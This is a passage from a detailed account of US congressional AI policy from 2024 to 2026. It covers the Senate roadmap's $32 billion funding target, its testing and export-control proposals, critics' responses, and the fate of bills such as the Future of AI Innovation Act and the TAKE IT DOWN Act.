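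Some of these choices are debatable. For example, someone else might count "consider a capabilities-based AI risk regime" as a study rather than possible legislation. The count of zero is less debatable, because the senators never said outright that Congress should make AI developers do anything in particular. The privacy law would bind AI developers only along with every other company that holds personal data, and the senators only suggested considering a law to make companies take reasonable steps to protect children.

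In more than half of the recommendations, the senators ask somebody to study a subject or to write or consider a law. Their requests for money are more definite, and 23 of the 24 are in the first part. Five recommendations cite a total of six pending bills, on subjects such as computing for researchers, small-business loans and data on automation. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the senators cited only its section on prize competitions. They mentioned neither licensing framework, although Romney's group had sent them its framework a month earlier.

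### Where the $32 billion came from

The roadmap first recommends that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress that issued its final report in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, was a guest at the first and ninth forums. According to the roadmap's summary of the second forum, everyone there agreed that the government should spend at least as much as the commission had recommended.

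The commission got its figure by doubling existing spending five times, not by adding up the costs of particular programs. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of its plan for action, started from the roughly $1 billion that the government had spent on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2020 and recommended doubling spending every year to reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026. The roadmap's appendix gives the last three steps as $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026, which implies that the doubling would have begun with $2 billion in fiscal 2022.

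The commission wanted rapid growth because professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, trained people were scarce, and technical standards lagged behind the technology. It also wanted a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, to turn research into usable technology, with a budget rising to $20 billion a year across AI and other fields. The four senators kept the $32 billion target but did not propose the agency, and they did not explain why the same amount was still right three years later without it.

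When the roadmap came out, the latest official spending figure was for fiscal 2023. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, put non-defense AI research that year at $2,949.2 million. The gap was therefore:

$32,000 million − $2,949.2 million = $29,050.8 million

To meet the target, annual spending would have had to rise by about $29 billion, to nearly 11 times its existing level. The president's request for fiscal 2024, $3,085.8 million, would have narrowed the gap only slightly. NITRD later reported that Congress had provided $2,977.5 million for that year, which leaves the gap at $29 billion. These totals include projects not mainly about AI, such as some work on robots. Only about $1.8 billion of the 2023 money went to research mainly about AI, and the target was 18 times that amount.

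The target was more than three times the National Science Foundation's 2024 budget of about $9 billion. Agencies would have needed time to hire people and find enough good projects, which is a practical reason to increase funding gradually, as the commission had proposed.

Congress had also capped its regular spending for two years, so the senators wanted "emergency" appropriations, which don't count toward the caps. Ambrose noted that Congress had provided similar emergency funding through the CHIPS and Science Act. Schumer added that defense would probably need about as much again. If he meant a yearly amount, the total would be roughly $64 billion a year.

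The figure caused some confusion. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, gave it as spending over the next three years. The roadmap says "per year," and three years at that level would cost $96 billion. Schumer added to the confusion in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap* by calling it "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding," which sounds like a single payment.

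Some of the money would have gone to safety, including AI testing at NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and work on biological, chemical and nuclear threats that AI might make worse. The senators did not say how much should go to any of these, or to the chip research, robotics and small-business programs that would have shared the money.

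### Testing and the "capabilities-focused" approach

The senators began the part on AI risks by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards." This voluntary advice is the closest the roadmap comes to saying that some models should stay off the market. The industry had no agreed standards for dangerous abilities, and Amodei had told the Senate ten months earlier that the science of testing was in its infancy. A company could therefore follow the advice by deciding that its own tests were good enough.

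The senators preferred to base any future rules on an AI system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, though they noted that guests had proposed sorting systems by the computing power used to train them, their size, or their use. A test of abilities in biology might catch the small but dangerous model that Microsoft's Smith had described to the Senate.

Altman had also preferred this kind of threshold, while IBM and Ng wanted Congress to regulate uses. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security favored focusing on capabilities. In *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), she said this would let most work on AI and biotechnology continue unhindered. She regretted that the senators had not encouraged Congress to clarify who would be liable for models with dangerous biological abilities.

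The senators knew that such tests might not be good enough yet. Where they weren't, committees could explore "proxy metrics", which would again allow computing power to be used as a temporary measure. This was a sensible compromise, quite similar to the one in Romney's bill.

The roadmap is much vaguer about what would happen after a test. It encourages committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when the law should require testing before release. Congress would therefore need to agree on the criteria, decide that some models met them, and write the requirement. The senators did not say who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that failed. They also did not take a side on open models, but wanted committees to investigate the effects of different ways of releasing a system.

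Two other proposals were more modest. One was to explore creating a center where AI companies and the government could share information about risks, as banks and power companies already do about cyberattacks. The other was legislation to fund research on identifying and managing dangerous abilities in AI systems.

### AGI, export controls and secret models

The senators discussed AGI only in the roadmap's national security section. They wrote that there was no wide agreement on what it meant or when a company would have achieved it. They encouraged committees to define it with experts' help, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and base a policy on the answers.

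This order has a serious weakness, because experts had not agreed on a definition in decades of trying, and their estimates at the eighth forum had ranged from zero to double digits. If a committee waited for agreement, somebody could build AGI before it acted. Congress can require tests for specific abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, without defining AGI, and the senators' own preference for capabilities was consistent with that approach.

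The senators were more definite about AGI development abroad. American intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' work on AGI, and the senators wanted committees to consider legislation to strengthen and continue that monitoring. The roadmap doesn't propose similar monitoring of American companies, which were ahead in this work.

The senators wanted a way to determine "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems." Existing controls mainly covered chips. Controls on the models themselves would affect developers who wanted to sell access abroad or publish a model for anyone to download. The senators also wanted committees to look into building security mechanisms into advanced chips.

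The roadmap also proposed that committees work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The proposal was based on Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, which the government treats as secret from the moment anyone creates them, even a private company. Classification could be stronger than licensing, because a developer refused a license can fix its model and try again, but it could not sell a classified model to the public at all. The proposal is one sentence long and calls only for a framework for deciding when classification would apply.

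The senators also accepted that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, but they worried mostly about adversaries obtaining a system. They said nothing specific about a system that its own developer could not control.

### The "doomsday" forum under another name

Miller's tracker lists the subject of the eighth forum as risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios, while the roadmap calls the forum "Safeguarding Against AI Risks." The new name fits the roadmap's tone, but the senators kept the subject. Their introduction gives "potential doomsday scenarios" as one of the reasons they formed the group, and the summary of the forum also uses the word "doomsday."

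*The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* (2024), a close reading by the AI policy writer Mowshowitz, points out that the words "catastrophic" and "existential" each appear only once, in that summary. The word "extinction" does not appear at all.

More importantly, the summary leaves out Schumer's closing statement in December that everyone could agree Congress must create and enforce guardrails, including on long-term risks. It says instead that participants mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration. That may describe a divided group more accurately, but it gave committees much less reason to write a law.

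### Civil rights groups and the shadow report

The companies were pleased with the roadmap. IBM's Krishna, who had come to the first forum to argue against licensing, promised to help put it into effect. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that the roadmap contained no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a single federal AI agency.

Most civil-society groups disliked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected about twenty responses. Many of the critics argued that AI was already making unfair decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and that the senators had barely addressed the problem. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, including twice in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties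 Union objected to the senators' acknowledgment that "some have concerns" about unequal effects. Venzke argued that there was already plenty of evidence of these effects, and that the law should require audits and let people challenge decisions.

Several of the critics had attended the forums. Venkatasubramanian, who had been at the second, joked that the senators might have used ChatGPT to write the roadmap. Haven, a guest at the eighth, called it "a warmed-over white paper" of suggestions to consider or explore. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the nine forums themselves a "stalling tactic."

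On May 20, critics published an alternative. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), subtitled a "shadow report," lists 13 contributing organizations, including AI Now and Color Of Change. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that also contributed, counted 53 organizations and individuals behind it. Hartzog, who had warned the Senate about "half measures" the previous September, signed it.

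The contributors collected 206 sources under 11 headings, including racial justice, immigration, competition and climate change, to show that Congress already had enough evidence to legislate. They thought it futile to analyze the roadmap in detail. They also complained that 41 percent of the forum participants had ties to the technology industry and that Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, had brought no AI bills to the floor.

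The complaint about the schedule is stronger than the one about attendance, since 41 percent is not a majority. But that the forums caused the delay is harder to show, because committees could write bills throughout, and Blumenthal and Hawley had not turned their framework into a bill either. None of the shadow report's headings was about catastrophic risk, so Congress could have followed the report closely and still done nothing about that risk.

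Schumer defended the roadmap as balanced and said the plan had always been to hand the work to committees. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he said, according to The Hill. He expected a good number of committees to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had attended the first forum, had expected the roadmap's shortcomings. She told Roll Call that it was a guidance document by a bipartisan group and that specific legislation was unlikely in an election year (*Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*, 2024). Even so, she thought the senators could have engaged more with particular problems, such as AI in criminal justice.

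### Critics worried about catastrophe

People who worked on catastrophic risk were more divided. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) was scathing. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that a year of listening had produced no draft legislation and that the roadmap had "no destination." The center had already published a model bill to create an office to collect information about dangerous AI abilities and prepare to intervene.

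Others saw progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, called the roadmap an important step forward. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed its recognition of the risks from AGI. Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the call for a six-month pause, and had been a guest at the second forum. Mowshowitz thought the senators had asked good questions about risk and was pleasantly surprised that the roadmap included AGI and controls on chips, but he concluded that "they punt" on the answers.

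In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 2024), the Future of Life Institute praised the senators' grasp of the subject but worried that leaving everything to committees would take too long, especially with an election coming. It also argued against treating AGI as a single threshold, because the danger grows gradually with ability. It proposed a federal authority, licenses for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and independent auditors who could block a release. Developers of the most advanced systems would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

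The institute also suggested covering any model that crossed one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ training operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training text, or a certain score on a test of abilities. The threshold for operations would probably have covered GPT-4, and the one for training text DeepSeek's V3, both of which fell below Romney's threshold. But the training text threshold would also have covered Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that can run on a laptop and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Using several thresholds catches more of the dangerous models but also subjects many harmless ones to audits.

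The four senators told all these critics that the committees would legislate. The roadmap gives a more specific answer, that knowledge of the risks was still developing and better ways to manage them might emerge. This is a good reason to write rules that a regulator can change as it learns, which the senators asked for. It does little to justify waiting, since they had also said that committees could use rough measures until better ones existed.

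Some people thought the senators had worried too much. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, objected to provisions based on "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks." His examples were new export controls and the comparison with nuclear secrets. The senators could answer that they had proposed only a way of deciding "when, or if," to use such powers.

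### Objections to the money

Critics objected to the $32 billion for very different reasons. Kak and West feared that it would strengthen the large companies that already supplied AI's infrastructure. Researchers with federal AI grants often have to spend part of the money on computing, most of which comes from a few companies. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said the plan risked subsidizing the wealthiest companies while delaying regulation. The shadow report's contributors accepted public investment in principle but wanted Congress to attach a public purpose to it.

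The roadmap partly addresses this concern. In it, the senators support the National AI Research Resource, a shared national system of computing and data for researchers, and want people in all 50 states to have access to it. That would help universities that can't afford their own equipment. But the government might still buy or rent the computing from the same companies, and the senators proposed no conditions to prevent that.

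Mowshowitz thought parts of the list were wasteful. He expected little from the programs for small businesses and preferred to cut those businesses' taxes, and he noted that the senators had not said how much each item would cost or how to pay for it. The total troubled him less, because he thought economic growth could cover it. Omaar, who had been skeptical of catastrophic risk at the eighth forum, liked the roadmap but thought it focused too much on research and that the country also needed a plan to get businesses and government to use AI.

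Rounds defended the cost, saying the money "will pay dividends to the taxpayers" in the long term, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). He also pointed to spending by China. Schumer stressed that both Republicans in the group supported the figure and had warned that the country would otherwise fall behind. Public research often pays for itself, and citing competition with China was probably the best way to win Republican votes. But these arguments would have supported $10 billion or $50 billion just as well.

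The money also needed approval from the Republican-controlled House. Schumer said he would soon discuss the subject with Speaker Mike Johnson, who had set up an AI task force in February.

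## What happened to AI bills and funding in 2024

The committees did much of what Schumer's group had asked. By mid-September 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee had approved ten AI bills and the House Science Committee nine. None of the nineteen became law before the Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and most never reached the floor.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted more than 150 AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024, according to VCU's Wilder School, a public policy school. Totals vary with what counts as an AI bill. By September 2023, the law firm Mintz (2023) had found over 100 bills that mentioned AI, but it tracked only those that mainly concerned AI regulation or would create significant rules or programs.

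Congress passed very little of this. The must-pass defense bills of December 2023 and December 2024 both included AI provisions, but neither regulated the companies that develop frontier models. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) called the 2024 provisions the first, and probably the only, ones to pass in the 118th Congress, but the 2023 act already had some, including rewards for people who find flaws in AI models the military uses.

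### What the Future of AI Innovation Act would have done

Of the bills that cleared a committee, the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178, was probably the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It would have established the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, in law. The institute existed because of Biden's executive order, which any later president could cancel. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to cancel the order, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted.

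Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill with Young in April 2024. In the version the committee approved, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) gave NIST 90 days to establish the institute. The institute would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It could examine only public information and whatever companies chose to share. It could also support red-teaming, check whether existing tests worked, and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. The bill expressly gave the institute's director no new enforcement power.

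Another part of the bill, more relevant to catastrophic risk, would have had NIST and the Energy Department set up a joint program to test AI systems, using the national laboratories and, if necessary, classified facilities. The bill required the program to prioritize security problems, including AI that could carry out cyberattacks on its own and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also required officials to consider testing models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because these might help someone create a pandemic. Companies would have submitted their models voluntarily, and the program would have ended after seven years.

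This program would have helped with the lack of reliable tests, a problem Amodei had raised. S. 4178 could have been a step toward licensing, but unlike licensing, it would have let a company decline to take part, or release a model that did badly on every test.

The rest of the bill was about innovation. The government would have picked 20 public datasets to improve for training AI, offered prizes for solving hard technical problems, and worked with friendly countries on standards. Congress's audit office would have studied which existing laws and regulations held AI back.

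The committee's version was also milder than the original. The April bill had the institute develop practices for building "safe" AI, which the committee changed to "reliable and secure." The committee also dropped a provision for the institute to develop guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm. Incident reports would have been useful even to someone who opposed all regulation, since they help show whether regulation is necessary.

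### The July markup

The committee had planned to take up the bill in May, but pulled it and several others from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). It held the markup on July 31, just before the Senate's August break. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists the ten AI bills among dozens of other measures, on subjects such as sea turtles, hotel fees and illegal red snapper fishing.

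The bill's main opponent was Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In his opening statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and said that Congress should pass only incremental and targeted laws. But OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer, an AI policy publication.

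Cruz offered several amendments, including one that would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, the White House's earlier statement of principles for AI, and anything similar. Axios (2024) reported that no other senator supported it. The committee also rejected other amendments that would have weakened the executive order.

The committee adopted an amendment that became Section 304. It would have required the president, within a week of enactment, to forbid federal agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas. Nine were general ideas about race and sex, such as the idea that one race is inherently superior to another, and four concerned AI or its data. Agencies could not have encouraged developers to design AI systems to avoid worse results for particular groups, or to check for such results before releasing a system. Nor could they have reviewed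 training data for what they considered bias or misinformation.

IT Brew (2024) reported that Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist who had attended Schumer's second forum, wrote that the amendment destroyed the bill and gutted the executive order. He had a good point about discrimination, which was a large part of the Biden administration's guidance on AI. But the amendment would not have affected tests for biological or cyber abilities, so most of what the bill could do about catastrophic risk would have survived.

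Section 305 was probably also Cruz's work, though it drew less attention. It required yearly audits of temporary fellows (people who work for an agency without being government employees) and of who paid them. In his opening statement, Cruz had complained that AI companies placed former employees inside the government to write rules for their own products.

Cantwell accepted the amendment on race and sex without contesting it. A committee spokesperson told FedScoop, as quoted by IT Brew, that Cantwell did not want to give Cruz a platform or delay the bill, and that there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation." The committee then approved S. 4178 by voice vote.

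This got the bill out of committee but made it harder to get through the full Senate. Democrats would want to remove Section 304 before the Senate voted, and removing it would give Cruz another reason to object. He had already said he would oppose the committee's AI bills unless the sponsors changed them before they reached the floor, according to FGS Global (2024), a consulting firm. Section 304 was still in the text when Cantwell reported the bill to the Senate on December 18, 20 weeks after the markup and 16 days before the Congress ended.

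### The House version

Obernolte introduced the House counterpart, H.R. 9497, on September 9, 2024, with Lieu and the two senior members of the House Science Committee, Republican Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Democrat Zoe Lofgren of California. The committee approved it two days later by voice vote.

The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) covered only the institute and a group of outside advisers. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability and, like the Senate bill, gave it no power to regulate. It also barred federal, state and local agencies from using information that a company shared under the bill to regulate that company. This would have encouraged companies to cooperate, including by reporting dangerous abilities, but officials might have learned of a serious danger and been unable to use what they knew.

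The committee argued mostly about money. The bill authorized $10 million for one year. Lofgren said this was far less than the work required, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the figure so that Congress could provide more. Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" and twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. His comparison is odd, since Congress had provided the institute alone with $10 million that year. Stevens withdrew the amendment, saying "the point had to be made."

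Lofgren also disliked the new name, which she thought would confuse people at home and abroad. Committee staff did not think the House and Senate bills would be hard to reconcile. Republican staff described the House version as "stripped down," and Democratic staff said there was "nothing we can't address in conference."

The bill had unusually broad support. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the Center for AI Policy, which had called the Senate roadmap a road to nowhere. Opening the markup, Lucas said that none of the committee's nine AI bills imposed regulations or burdensome requirements. Another of the nine bills would have improved standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. The House never voted on H.R. 9497.

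### Why the year-end talks failed

Supporters then hoped to attach the two bills to must-pass legislation after the November election. In October, companies including Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to Congress asking it to act by the end of the year. Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would advance, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was less hopeful and cared more about the budget, saying that legislation without more money would be "just noise."

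The election removed most of the Republicans' reason to compromise, because they had won the Senate and were about to keep the House, and could write any AI law themselves in January. Axios (2024) noted a week after the vote that Congress had only 24 legislative days left, and that Senate Democrats mainly wanted to use theirs to confirm Biden's judicial nominees. By December 6, Engine's *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024) listed AI among the subjects Congress had left off its year-end agenda.

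Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, who he said walked away after the election even though he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year. Axios also traced the failure to a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz, who saw S. 4178 as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. Cruz was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, so his opposition mattered even more than it had in July.

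This frustrated Young. He told Axios that since the sponsors had settled on the policy, nobody had "offered a substantive objection to it," and that he would happily rename the institute. He was right that the bill imposed very little on anyone, but Cruz had offered a substantive objection. Cruz thought a federal safety body would lead to regulation even if it began with voluntary standards, and some supporters of S. 4178 hoped it would.

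Schumer's account is fair, but it leaves out the Democrats' own choices. Cruz had been objecting since July, and Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule all year. Four Republicans sponsored S. 4178, namely Young, Rounds, Blackburn and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. If every Democrat had supported it, Schumer would have needed five more Republicans to end a filibuster, along with several days of floor time. He might well have found the votes, but he didn't try, and by December it was too late to do anything except attach the bill to a larger one.

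Negotiators left the institute out of both the defense bill, which Congress passed on December 18, and the year-end spending bill, which congressional leaders had published the night before. The two separate bills on the institute therefore expired when that Congress ended.

### Where the other bills stopped

A bill could also fail much earlier or get somewhat further. The table shows how far eight of the main AI bills advanced in the 118th Congress.

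| Bill | Purpose | Furthest point | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Let people sue AI companies | Request for unanimous consent, December 2023 | Cruz objected |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI content about candidates | Senate Rules Committee, May 2024 | A Republican senator objected on the floor |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Require risk assessments for some AI | Senate Commerce, July 2024 | No floor vote |
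| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Establish the institute in law | Senate Commerce, July 2024 | No floor vote |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | Establish the institute in law | House Science, September 2024 | No floor vote |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing | Committees in both chambers | No floor vote in either |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of intimate deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate, July 2024 | No House vote |
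| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Remove intimate images from platforms | Passed the Senate, December 2024 | House Republicans dropped it from the spending bill |

Hawley made the first attempt to pass one of these bills on December 13, 2023, when he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his and Blumenthal's bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. He said it would let parents take these companies to court on the "same terms as anybody else," according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

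Cruz's objection was enough to stop Hawley's bill. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he wanted to reform it rather than remove it. He also pointed out that no committee had considered the bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) reported. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill removed the protection whenever the conduct at issue involved "the use or provision" of generative AI, and a group of civil society organizations opposed it. Wording that broad might have exposed a website to lawsuits over posts that its users had written with a chatbot. Cruz's complaint about the lack of committee review was reasonable, because a markup is the normal place to fix such a problem.

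Unlike the other bills, those on elections would be of little use after November 2024. The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved the ban on deceptive AI content about candidates on May 15, the day the roadmap came out. At the end of July she asked for unanimous consent to pass it, but Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected, and the ban had not become law by the election.

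S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, was the most demanding of the bills that cleared the Commerce Committee, which approved it by voice vote. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it with Klobuchar and six others, three of them Republicans (U.S. Congress, 2024). It would have required companies that used AI for the most critical purposes to carry out detailed risk assessments. NIST would also have recommended safeguards to federal agencies for a wider group of "high-impact" systems. Because the bill regulated uses, as IBM had wanted, it would have done little about a dangerous model that nobody had yet put to a critical use.

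Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025, which should have helped. But he, Klobuchar and Cruz were still negotiating a new AI safety bill in September 2026, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Their cooperation was itself a change, given how Cruz had treated the bills of 2024.

The CREATE AI Act would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, which the government had been running as a pilot since January 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 7, and it was the only one of the ten AI bills to get a recorded vote. The House committee approved its own version by voice vote in September. The bill imposed no regulations, so opponents may have objected to its cost.

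Two more bills from the July markup dealt with testing. The VET AI Act would have directed NIST to write guidelines for outside evaluators who check how companies build and test their systems, and the TEST AI Act concerned government facilities for testing AI. Neither reached the floor. Many bills on the government's own use of AI also failed, according to Nextgov's *Here are the tech bills the 118th Congress passed* (2025).

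### The money

The roadmap called for emergency appropriations to raise non-defense AI spending quickly toward $32 billion a year, but Congress did not provide them. Congress had finished the fiscal 2024 spending laws in March, two months before the roadmap came out, and those laws left non-defense AI research at about $3 billion.

The same laws gave the AI Safety Institute its first $10 million but cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 percent. In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to government computer systems. Stevens welcomed the money but told FedScoop that safety work needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations." It is hard to hire scientists with a one-time grant because they want to know they will still have a job in two years.

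Companies trying to build AGI spent the institute's yearly appropriation about every 45 minutes, based on Russell's 2023 figure of $10 billion a month. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so the institute did not need to match their spending, but it had to compete with them for staff.

Fiscal 2025, which began on October 1, 2024, was the first budget that Congress could have changed in response to the roadmap. Congress never passed full spending bills for that year. It extended existing funding in September and December, then extended most of it again in March 2025, through the end of September. Such extensions generally keep programs at their old funding level, which made a tenfold increase unlikely. Axios (2024) reported that NIST and the National Science Foundation had been hoping for more money, and that their heads had warned Congress that cuts would make it harder to compete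 with China.

### What did pass

The AI provisions in the December 2024 defense bill mostly directed the military to use more AI. Mintz describes pilot programs and other projects to help the government adopt AI for defense, and concludes that the provisions did not substantially regulate anyone's use of it. The provisions could become law easily because the Armed Services committees, which wrote the bill, also oversee the department the programs were for.

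The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest exception to the general failure. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a request, and makes it a crime to knowingly publish them. Cruz wrote the bill with Klobuchar and called it a "tailored solution to a real problem." The Commerce Committee passed it in July in a group of uncontroversial bills, and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent in early December.

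The bill almost became law that month. Congressional leaders included it in the spending bill they published on December 17. President-elect Trump complained that the spending bill was full of Democratic "giveaways," and House Republicans dropped many of its unrelated bipartisan measures, according to The Washington Times (2025). Their new version, two days later, left out the TAKE IT DOWN Act and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Cruz urged the House to pass his bill separately, Axios (2024) reported, but the House did not.

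Almost nobody opposed Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act, so starting again in the new Congress delayed it by only a few months. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

The act had advantages that a law on catastrophic risk would lack. Its victims could describe what had happened to them, and its duties fell on websites, which already had staff to remove content. Its supporters did not have to agree on how dangerous AI would become. Cruz, who had done the most to stop the other AI bills, also supported it. Its success shows that Congress could still pass a law on a particular harm from AI, but it is little evidence of whether Congress would let an agency block a new model.

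### The institute and the research resource in 2026

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, as the institute's supporters had feared, but his administration kept the institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with less emphasis on safety in general and more on national security and helping American companies. Supporters of S. 4178 had been too pessimistic about the institute's survival, but they were right that a new administration could change its purpose without asking Congress if no law established it.

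Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It had provided the same amount two years earlier, when AI models were much weaker.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a new bill by Obernolte to establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right amount. Stevens had also withdrawn hers in 2024. The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want a fight over money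 to endanger the bill.

The committee approved the CREATE AI Act at the same meeting, 29 to 0. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that both bills went to the full House, which had not voted on either by mid-September. In the Senate, S. 3952 closely follows the structure of S. 4178 but would create a "Center" instead of a "Safety Institute," the kind of change that Young had offered to make. All of these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, 2027.

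## The House task force report of December 2024

The House studied AI through a task force of 24 members, half from each party. Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, set it up in February 2024, three months before the Senate roadmap came out. In its report, published on December 17, the task force favored regulating AI sector by sector and in small steps. It recommended a study of whether federal law should override state AI laws. Five months later, the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years.

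### What the task force could and could not do

Obernolte chaired the task force, with Lieu as co-chair. Both knew the subject unusually well for members of Congress. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Lieu studied computer science and signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023. Other members included Foster and Stevens, who later argued for more money for AI safety, and Jacobs and Beyer, who helped write the SAFE AI Act in 2026.

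The two House leaders asked for principles, recommendations and policy proposals that both parties could support. Johnson said they had created the task force "to ensure America continues leading in this strategic arena" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). The leaders therefore put American leadership first in their instructions to Obernolte and Lieu, although they also asked them to consider guardrails.

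The task force had no legislative jurisdiction, so the House could not refer bills to it, and it could not hold a markup or send anything to the House floor. Its members came from 20 committees, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), and could only take their ideas back to those committees.

The members published their report 17 days before the Congress ended, too late for quick results. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Republicans were also about to control both chambers and the White House. They therefore had little need to follow a plan they had negotiated with Democrats.

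The process trained a small group of lawmakers. The members met more than 100 experts over several months, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). Schumer's forums had more guests, but few senators went to most of them. Task force members later sponsored the two main House proposals on frontier AI in 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. They might have done so anyway, but repeated meetings of a small group are probably more likely to produce sponsors than a large event that lawmakers attend once.

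### Fifteen chapters and a test for new problems

The task force's report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to its own summary, quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Some secondary sources give 85 recommendations. Sources also differ on the report's length. Iyer and Hendrix give 253 pages, while DLA Piper and *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) give 273. The lower figure probably leaves out the pages before the main text.

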